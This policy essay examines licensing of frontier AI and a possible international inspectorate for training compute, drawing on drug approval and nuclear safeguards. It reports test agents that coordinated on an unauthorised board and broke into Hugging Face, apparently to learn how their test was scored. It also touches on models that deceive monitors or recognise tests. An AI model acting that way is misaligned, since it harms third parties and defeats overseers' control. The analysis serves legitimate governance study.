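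By August the model is ready, and the company wants its own engineers to use it. The agency decides which networks and files the model may reach, how many copies may run at once and whether it may work on its successor. As evidence, the company shows that its monitors catch deliberately planted misbehaviour and that it can stop every copy. The law could add Amodei's waiting period of 60 to 90 days before any work on a successor. If this stage fails, it will probably be because the company starts using the model early and calls this testing. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, proposes quarterly reports on how far developers have automated their research and how well people supervise it. Examiners inside the company could compare these reports with its computer logs.

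In November the company applies to release the model in its robots and over the internet. It submits a safety case, and outside testers report what the model does with its filters on and off. The agency can allow one use and refuse another. For example, it can permit 1,000 robots in homes but refuse publication of the weights, which nobody could undo. Officials may approve a model with a rare but terrible fault, or refuse a safe one because the public would blame them for an accident but would never notice a missed benefit.

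The following year the company updates the model every month and lets the robots order medicines. The agency has to decide which changes need a new approval, using the same tests before and after each update. The ARI framework would require developers to report material changes in automated research within four business days, and a licensing law could set a similar deadline for product changes. Small updates are the main problem because their effects compound. If the law required approval only when a single update increases a dangerous ability by more than 20%, ten updates of 10% each would multiply that ability by about 2.6, and the company would never have to apply for approval.

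If a researcher shows that a stranger can talk a company's licensed robots into unlocking the front door, the licensing agency must decide whether to suspend the model, suspend only the door function, or do nothing. To decide, it needs a demonstration that its own staff can repeat and a comparison with other robots. A suspension order must specify what happens to robots in use, because a robot that is carrying a child should put the child down before it stops. The company can appeal to a judge, who must hear the case within days. The agency may still act too late, or the company may accept unreasonable conditions because waiting for a ruling would cost more.

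### Would a licence at release have come too late?

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, as it reported in the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents had been taking part in a test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, which investigated, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation. They had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to want mainly to find out how the test was scored. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI over the incident, according to Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*

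A licence for release would not have prevented this, because it controls what customers receive, and the agents were running in the company's own test. Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, OpenAI would have had to answer the Energy Department's questions about the system but would not have needed permission for the test. The incident fits a wider pattern, as the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) finds that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

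A release licence could even increase this danger. If the agency demands proof of how well a model attacks computers, every developer has to run attack tests with the filters off, and a licence that starts at release leaves those tests unregulated.

Permission to train would not necessarily have helped, because an agency could have approved a sensible plan in 2025 and still known nothing about a faulty test in July 2026. The critical decision was how to contain agents in a dangerous test, which belongs to the stage of internal use. Developers run far too many tests for officials to approve each one, but officials could license the test facility instead. Under biosafety rules, a public authority can approve a laboratory for a given hazard level, and the laboratory can then do many experiments without asking again. An AI developer could likewise get a licence for a test facility with isolated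 networks, live monitoring and a means of stopping all agents at once. Inspectors would check the facility without notice.

The rule would have to apply to public testers too, since AISI's agents also attacked real targets that month. A facility licence is limited because the company's plan may describe a network as isolated when it is not, and an inspector would discover this only by trying to get out of the network.

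Release is still a sensible point for a second decision, because most of the people who might use a model to make a weapon get access only then, and publishing the weights makes every later decision ineffective. A licence that applied only at release would therefore have come too late for Hugging Face, but it could still be in time to prevent other kinds of harm.

### How sure must the agency be?

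Let B be the benefit of releasing a system if it is safe, H the harm if it is not, and p the probability of the harm. Approval gives B with probability 1 − p and costs H with probability p, so its expected value is (1 − p)B − pH. Refusal gives zero. Approval is therefore worthwhile only if

p < B/(B + H).

If the possible harm (H) is as large as the benefit (B), the agency should approve anything with less than a 50% chance of causing that harm. If H is 1,000 times B, the limit is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. For a model with a benefit of $5 billion and a possible harm of $5 trillion, approval has an expected net benefit of about $2.5 billion if the chance of harm is 0.05%, but an expected net cost of about $20 billion if the chance is 0.5%. The agency would have to be able to tell these two probabilities apart.

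Tests alone can't do that. About 3,000 clean, independent runs would show with 95% confidence that a model fails in less than 0.1% of runs. But p is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe at any time while people use it. A model that does a million tasks a day for a year has 365 million opportunities to cause one. To keep the total probability below 0.1%, its failure rate would have to be below one in 365 billion tasks, and testers would need more than a trillion clean runs to show this. Even those runs would prove little if the model recognised the tests, or if attackers later found a method the testers had not tried.

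A safety case is meant to close the gap by combining tests with reasons why a failure would not lead to disaster. The robot company might estimate a 1% chance that its model ever attempts a serious attack, a 10% chance that the monitors miss it and a 10% chance that the network barriers fail. Multiplying these gives 0.01%, well within the limit. But the multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. If a model that can deceive the monitors can always get through the barriers as well, the result is 0.1%, which leaves no safety margin. An examiner would spend most of their time looking for such common causes. The 1% is also a judgement, and two competent experts might differ about it by a factor of ten.

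The agency can also reduce H. If it first allows only 1,000 robots, with no access to other computers and with their weights guarded, the worst plausible harm might be ten times the release's benefit. The limit then rises to 1/11, or about 9%, and testers have a realistic chance of showing that the risk is lower. Conditions on a licence can therefore help more than another round of tests.

The formula leaves out who gains and who loses. Much of B goes to the developer and its customers, while H could fall on people who never used the product. The formula also treats refusal as final, although an agency can wait for better evidence while giving up only part of B.

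### How drug approval deals with rare harm

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same problem with medicines. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must submit laboratory results and a plan, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Trials usually start with a few dozen volunteers, continue with up to several hundred patients and finish with up to about 3,000. The company moves to a larger trial only if the earlier results justify it. Before the company can sell the drug, the FDA must find substantial evidence that it works and conclude that its benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use.

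These trials cannot rule out rare harm either. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular reaction, up to one patient in 1,000 could still have it. The FDA accepts this uncertainty and continues to collect reports after approval. It can require further studies, add warnings, limit who may prescribe a drug or withdraw approval. In 2004, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after five years on sale, because a longer trial had shown that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

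The agency also adjusts the evidence it requires to the disease. Since 1992 it has given some drugs for serious conditions accelerated approval on early signs of benefit, which their makers must then confirm. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), the economists Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat used a calculation like the one with B and H. They concluded that trials of drugs for the deadliest cancers should tolerate a much higher chance of approving a useless drug than the usual 2.5%, because patients have so little to lose. An AI agency could likewise accept weaker evidence for a model that helps hospitals repair vulnerable software than for one that writes advertisements.

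Much of this would transfer to AI, including starting small, approving a model for a stated use and continuing to monitor it. But drug approval works because rare harms usually appear one patient at a time. If a reaction kills one patient in 10,000, doctors can notice the first deaths and the FDA can act before most patients have taken the drug. A model's first serious failure could be a catastrophe, and every copy may share the fault. Developers may also change a model every month after approval, and unlike a drug, it may behave better in a trial than in use. Monitoring after approval would therefore help an AI agency mainly with harms that give some warning, such as attempted break-ins, and the agency would still need limits to guard against harms that might give none.

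### Objections to licensing

Ball objects in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that general-purpose AI creates too many kinds of risk for one FDA-style body to handle. Some proposals are open to this objection. The Hawley and Blumenthal bill includes damage to "healthy labor markets" among the incidents the Energy Department should investigate. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes a new expert agency to handle competition and data protection as well as safety tests, because AI companies depend on markets that Congress never regulated.

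The best reply is to limit the licensing authority to a short list of dangers, such as biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control, and leave the rest to existing bodies. Product regulators can deal with injuries, and labour departments with lost jobs. But an agency with so narrow a remit would not make most of the ethical judgements that early writers had in mind, such as whether a household robot may report what it overhears.

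Ball also objects that a licence would concentrate too much power over a fundamental technology, and that industry or its opponents would put pressure on whoever held that power. The Cato Institute, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, fears that a president could use a safety law to shut down models whose answers he dislikes. It therefore wants a clear threshold for harm and a hearing before a judge. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, describes the two sides of this dispute as on a collision course. Security officials want to keep powerful models from the state's enemies, while others find the resulting control illiberal and dangerous.

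Rasser replies that officials and companies already exercise this power without rules, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed. The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, the vice chair of the White House's AI task force, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that did not cooperate. A law with published criteria would limit officials more than the present arrangement, but only if it also took away their improvised powers. Otherwise, a president who lost in court under the new law could send another export letter.

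An AI agency could publish what triggers a review, how long it may take and what the possible outcomes are, without revealing the test questions. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades included published thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials kept their methods of assessment secret.

The US Constitution sets a further limit. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that restricting the open release of a model, or access to it through a company's servers, would be an administrative prior restraint, a rule requiring official permission before somebody may publish or speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court allowed such rules only if the censor decided quickly, went to court promptly and bore the burden of proof. The last condition conflicts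 with the main purpose of a safety case, which is to make the developer prove safety. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. A licence for storing and securing weights would therefore be easier to defend than one for publishing research.

Desai suspects that the leading companies want rules because they are losing customers to cheaper Chinese competitors and would get to define the barriers themselves. Their motives matter less if public scientists write the standards. The cost of a licence could also keep smaller competitors out, even if nobody intended it. If an application costs $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a start-up may not be able to apply at all. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework would exempt most small companies, and an agency could also charge fees in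 proportion to revenue. A small company with an exceptionally dangerous model should not be exempt, but the agency could pay for its tests at public expense to keep the market open.

The most difficult objection to a licence is delay. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* estimates that Chinese developers, most of whom publish their weights, are months behind the American leaders, so holding back an American model would gain months, or a year at most. It would also give great power to the few who had access, and if several generations of models came out at once, society would have no time to adapt. If a developer lost $200 million in sales a week, a 60-day review would cost it about $1.7 billion, and patients or programmers who could have used the model would also be worse off.

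A few months can still be valuable if defenders use them to repair software, as in Project Glasswing, and a licence could make such early access a standard condition. The agency can also shorten the wait by starting its examination while a model is being trained. A fixed deadline would help too, but the law must specify what happens if the agency misses it. Automatic approval would be reasonable for most models, because it stops officials from refusing by doing nothing. Models in the highest hazard class should wait for a decision, because automatic approval would let an overworked agency pass the systems it understood least. Their developers could ask a court to order the agency to decide, though not to approve. A licence in one country can't stop a foreign developer from training an equally capable model and publishing it.

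## An international inspectorate and how it could check what is trained

National licences apply only within the country that issues them, so several writers want an international body to control training everywhere. They take most of their ideas from the control of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority that would own all dangerous nuclear production. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, leaves production to the states and inspects it.

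### Owning the plants or inspecting them

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the ownership plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An International Atomic Development Authority would have owned or managed every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would have licensed and inspected the rest. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any enrichment plant not run by the authority would have been a violation. When states may run their own plants, inspectors have to work out what each one is for.

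Baruch also insisted that no state should be able to use its UN Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

The IAEA has much less power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers do not have to. The agency's board of 35 states usually decides by majority. It can report a state to the Security Council but cannot punish anyone itself.

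Each state first declares what nuclear material it has, where the material is and how each facility works. Inspectors then check the accounts. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 200 kg, they should find 600 kg. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote the agency's count of more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

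The IAEA tries to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For material that could go almost straight into a weapon, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month. Accounting alone cannot achieve this at a large plant, so the agency must also rely on seals and cameras. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the measurements have an error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

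Iraq had joined the treaty, and the IAEA regularly inspected the material it declared, but after the Gulf War of 1991 inspectors discovered that it had also been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site they had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter. In response, the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it must declare more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice, take samples to look for traces of nuclear material and interview operators. An AI inspectorate would also have to search for undeclared data centres as well as check the declared ones.

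### A single project, a two-power council or a UN agency

The proposal closest to Baruch's plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) describes it as the world's only AGI project, in which researchers from all member states would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Nobody else could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. A company that crossed a lower "danger threshold" would have to convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that its model was safe.

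MAGIC would also maintain a way to halt AI development in an emergency. Governments would test emergency shutdowns in regular drills, for example by having OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT for a few minutes. States that joined would get technical help, and states that stayed out would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions. Miotti names the United States, the United Kingdom and China among the powers that would have to agree, but does not set out how members would vote, which is a serious gap because they would decide when MAGIC could build a powerful system. He hoped most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, but they did not.

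A single project would end the race between developers, and any other large training run would be a violation, whatever its purpose. But a spy would need to infiltrate only one organisation, and whoever controlled that organisation would have no competitor.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a complete treaty that would stop everyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Models that existed before the treaty could receive at most 10²³ FLOP of further training.

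The draft treaty would not let the household robot company train even the smaller planner, with 100 billion parameters, because training it takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The company could keep using a planner trained before the treaty. It could also ask for an exemption, which the draft allows for activities such as self-driving vehicles, but a general-purpose planner would be hard to justify under a treaty against general capability. The draft encourages research on robots for specific tasks and does not regulate their bodies.

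Any state could join, but the Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. It would decide by consensus and appoint the head of a technical body, and either member could veto that body's decisions. In an emergency, the head alone could change a threshold for 30 days. Other states could recommend amendments and attend a conference every three years, but the council could amend the treaty without their consent. This would keep decisions fast, but to join, perhaps 190 other governments would have to accept rules that the United States and China could rewrite.

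A surprise visit to a suspected site, called a challenge inspection, would need the council's approval. Because the council would decide by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Baruch had tried to remove that kind of veto. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each power's own intelligence services, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

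States outside the treaty would normally get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. A member leaving the treaty would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large clusters. If there were credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence, other states could respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues spell out these responses because they think the treaty depends on deterrence. They cite the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran's nuclear sites in 2025 as military precedents. Neither country had nuclear weapons, but a strike on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a nuclear war.

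*Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (The Millennium Project, 2024) proposes a UN agency that would certify each state's procedure for licensing AGI instead of examining every system itself. Before getting a licence, a developer would have to prove in an audit that its system was safe, and authorised third parties would later make unannounced inspections. The agency could examine code at random and, together with governments, intercept chips and electricity going to serious repeat offenders.

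The agency would cover only nonmilitary systems, so armies could still train models that companies were barred from training. The project recommends no voting rule and no specific way to treat states that stay out. Its recommendations draw on a survey in which 229 people answered at least one question. Of those who rated the plan for a UN agency supported by other international bodies, 47% expected it to be highly effective. The figure was 42% for a plan to put the most powerful chips into a few internationally supervised centres, with equal access for all members. The organisers recruited participants largely through their own network, so the figures do not show what governments would accept.

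Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* proposes national licences combined with an agency modelled on the IAEA. The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would negotiate the agreement. Those in charge of the chips would report how much computation the chips did to their own government and to the agency, and later the hardware would report it directly. The agency would set limits after consulting member states, which would make those limits law. States that did not sign would lose access to the best chips.

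### Registers, inspections and training records

All of these plans depend on knowing where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would start by monitoring the factories, because there are so few. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines needed to make them. China is developing its own supply chain, but monitoring new production still looks feasible. Taiwan could take part without signing the treaty. It already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States.

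Under the draft treaty, states would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list the type, number and location of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips but would have to put them in declared sites.

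Chips already sold are harder to find. Governments could search for them using sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informers. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. Larger sites are easier to find partly because they use more electricity. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes. A thousand chips use 1.4 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial area.

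At a declared site, inspectors could already count the chips, compare serial numbers with the register, and install seals and cameras. Military data centres are an exception, because armies do not want foreign inspectors inside them. The draft treaty therefore allows less physical access and more automatic monitoring at sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier to sign, but it limits inspectors' access to the sites where a government would be most likely to cheat.

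Counting chips does not show what they are doing, but power meters and heat sensors can show how hard they are working, and engineers could install these today. Network traffic reveals more, because thousands of chips training one model must constantly exchange results, whereas chips answering users' questions need much less contact with each other. Inspectors could therefore have the fast cables between the chips replaced with slow ones, which would let the chips run existing models but not train large new ones. Scher and colleagues warn that this works for the training methods of 2025 but may not work for newer ones. In newer methods, a model spends much of its training generating answers and receiving rewards for them, which looks more like ordinary use.

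To learn more, inspectors need the operator's records. With these, inspectors could account for computation much as the IAEA accounts for plutonium. A site with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, can do about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. Suppose the records account for 95% of this and the operator attributes the rest to faults and idle time. The remaining 5% is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run well over the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors could therefore miss a violation even if the accounts were accurate by ordinary standards, as they could at a large plutonium plant.

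Inspectors must also check that the records are true. During training, a developer can save a copy of the model at regular intervals, together with the code and data used in between. Inspectors can then start from one copy, repeat the computation and see whether they arrive at the next. If the developer has faked a tenth of the intervals, repeating 30 chosen at random has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of exposing at least one fake. For a run with 1,000 intervals, this takes 3% of the original computation.

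This method needs more research before two hostile states could rely on it. Different machines round numbers slightly differently, so repeating a computation may not give exactly the same result even when the developer has been honest. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, and a developer could use that allowance to hide cheating. The developer would also have to show foreign inspectors its code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets. The draft treaty limits this risk by having inspectors examine the code and data on site or through secure systems, and by forbidding them to take any data away.

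The most convenient solution would be a chip that reports what it is doing or stops working without a valid permit. Existing chips have too many security weaknesses to stop their owners from bypassing such controls. Scher and colleagues adopt a 2024 estimate that mechanisms able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. Fitting them to existing chips might take another one to two years, though less secure versions could be ready in months. In late 2025, they knew of no significant progress since the estimate appeared. They see two options for large clusters until the mechanisms are ready: keep inspectors on site or switch the chips off.

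### How long a forbidden training run takes

The length of a training run in seconds is its total number of operations divided by the number of useful operations all its chips together do per second. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days. The same run on 1,000 chips takes 100 times as long.

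| Chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days |
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years |

The estimate that 16 chips would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP depends on an assumed chip speed. Scher and colleagues allow for less precise arithmetic, which makes each chip about two and a half times as fast, and estimate that the same 16 chips would then take two years.

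To be sure of catching a run in progress, inspectors must leave less time between visits than the run takes. At a site with 1,000 chips, visits every three months would catch a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at least three times. At a site with 100,000 chips, even two visits a week could miss a run of that size. Small sites could manage with occasional visits, but large ones would need permanent staff or reliable automatic monitoring. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant.

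A lower limit makes inspection harder. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest site in the table could finish a forbidden training run during one night shift. A thousand chips could finish one in 29 days, so the register could be correct at two successive updates even if the owner had broken the treaty in between. Inspectors therefore need a way to check what the chips have been used for, as well as where they are.

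In a challenge inspection, the draft treaty gives a state 24 hours to let inspectors into a suspected site. In that time, 100,000 chips can do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. While they wait, officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site. These searches would work well against chip smuggling, but they would not stop someone from sending a finished model out over a network.

The same arithmetic gives the breakout time, the arms control term for how much warning other states would get if a government openly expelled the inspectors. The 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for one bomb. To be a year away from a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, a state could have no more than about 800 chips. If the danger began only at 10²⁷ FLOP, the level at which Aguirre would prohibit training, a state with 100,000 chips would still need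 289 days to reach it. Nobody can say how many chips a state could safely keep, because the level at which the danger begins is unknown.

Destroying most chips would lengthen the breakout time but also end many harmless uses of AI. Scher and colleagues mention less drastic options, such as the United States and China installing switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, or states keeping important machines in third countries that could confiscate them. The draft requires neither. Such switches would attract hackers, as would the receivers in RAND's plan for stopping robots.

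### Better algorithms and scattered chips

The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb does not change, but the computation needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued, training a model as capable as today's 10²⁵ FLOP model on 1,000 chips could take 96 days after one year, 32 days after two and 11 days after three. Inspectors visiting every three months would catch such a run in the first year but could miss it in the second.

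After four years, even 16 chips, which would be exempt from registration, could do it in about 223 days. Progress can also come suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computation by a factor of 7.2 on its own. An advance of that size would shorten the 289-day run to 40 days, and the developer might keep the advance secret.

An inspectorate could respond by lowering its limits, as Aguirre and Scher et al. both propose. But if it kept lowering them, it would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. Scher et al. doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong.

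Distributed training also weakens the limits. Sixty-three groups of 16 chips, each small enough to avoid registration, together contain 1,008 chips, as many as a medium-sized data centre. The draft treaty treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, but inspectors would first have to discover that the groups were connected.

Slow connections used to make such a scheme impractical. Suppose a model has 50 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 100 gigabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 13 minutes. If the groups had to exchange the model after every 10-second training step, they would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they could work alone for 500 steps, or 83 minutes, the exchange would add only about 16% to the training time. Researchers have been developing methods that allow such long gaps between exchanges.

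The draft treaty therefore also limits the memory of an unregistered cluster to 1,280 gigabytes. Ordinary training takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so such a cluster could train a model with at most about 80 billion parameters. The limit would prevent the simplest schemes, but engineers can reduce the memory each cluster needs by splitting a model between clusters or storing its numbers less precisely.

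The treaty would therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, by banning or controlling work on more efficient training, better AI chips and training across scattered sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check such restrictions, using the draft treaty as its example. It notes that researchers need computing power to test their ideas, that few people can advance the frontier, and that AI research will probably be automated. If researchers need many chips for their experiments, monitoring the chips also reveals some of the research. If AI systems take over the work, interviewing human researchers will reveal less, and monitoring what existing models do will matter more.

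Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors could interview them, keep track of where they work and protect informers. The draft would also place American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. These measures could uncover a large secret project but would be unlikely to detect three people working on a new idea with ordinary computers, as Scher and colleagues largely concede.

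Restricting research would do serious harm to science. A researcher who found a way to train a medical model with less computing power might not be allowed to publish it, because the same method could train a general one. Scher and colleagues dislike the restriction but think a limit on computing power would fail without it. Their own figures support this for a limit meant to last decades, but a limit meant to gain two or three years could work without a research ban if it started low enough to allow for the expected progress.

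### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The most important difference between models and plutonium is that people can copy models. An inspector can detect the theft of 8 kg of plutonium because the owner has 8 kg less, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance. The usual proposal is for an inspectorate to control training, since nobody can steal a model that was never trained, but this works only for future models. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP each to train, and many had open weights. The draft treaty lets people keep using these models and limits only how much further they can train them.

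Existing models can also do harm without further training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training because the models of the time were not obviously able to speed up research on superintelligence much. They warned that if a treaty came late, inspectors would have to check what running models do, which would be harder and more intrusive. A year later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An inspector who checked only the size of training runs would have had no reason to intervene.

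AI chips also have far more uses than plutonium. The same chip can run a chatbot, design a medicine or train a forbidden model, and it holds the data of customers who have nothing to do with the treaty. Defenders of inspection reply that nuclear technology also has peaceful uses, and that the IAEA exists partly so that states can have power stations without arousing suspicion. Chips also have the advantage that they usually become obsolete within a few years, whereas plutonium remains dangerous for thousands. If inspectors can track all new chips, a hidden stock of old ones will slowly become less important, unless algorithms improve faster than the chips age.

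The states under inspection would be different as well. The IAEA mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the strongest powers exempted themselves. An AI inspectorate would achieve little unless the United States and China, which lead the field, opened their data centres to inspectors. The agreements between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for this. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, inspectors could stand at the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, weighing large vehicles and X-raying some.

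Those treaties show that rivals can accept intrusive checks, but a missile is large, easy to count and slow to build. States can also withdraw from them. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of violations. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

The comparison supports inspections of large data centres, where inspectors can count the chips and the operator cannot easily move them. It is of little use for finished models or small groups of chips. The inspectorate would therefore be most effective against large companies and governments that train frontier models. National police and regulators would have to deal with people who misuse existing models.

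### The talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries whose consent matters most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about inspections. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. A few days later, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November.

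The governments did not fully agree on what to call the subject. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The choice of term could matter later, because a treaty on superintelligence might cover only systems that do not yet exist, while one on AI might cover every chatbot.

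The White House announcement gave no starting date for the incident channel. It also left open which incidents would count and what each side would have to disclose, as the Greek technology site InfoCom (2026) noted. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quoted experts on which incidents might qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Such an attack can easily cross borders, and Australia has reported that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

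Triolo added that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an attack it has not heard of, and OpenAI needed more than a week to establish that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face attack. The monitoring inside companies therefore limits how quickly an international channel can pass on warnings.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed. He said the two countries were still setting up the incident channel, and he expected them to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If they do, their experts could at least learn to describe a dangerous result in the same terms, as any later inspectors would need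 to.

Scher and colleagues imagine reaching their treaty in stages. In the early stages, the United States and China set up secure channels, make confidential disclosures about their most important AI systems every year and notify each other before large training runs. Limits and inspections come later. By early December 2026, the two countries had agreed on the channel but had announced no disclosures, no advance notice of training and no register of chips. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September summit might already have achieved close to the most that relations between them allow. In his view, the United States is ahead and China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit now.
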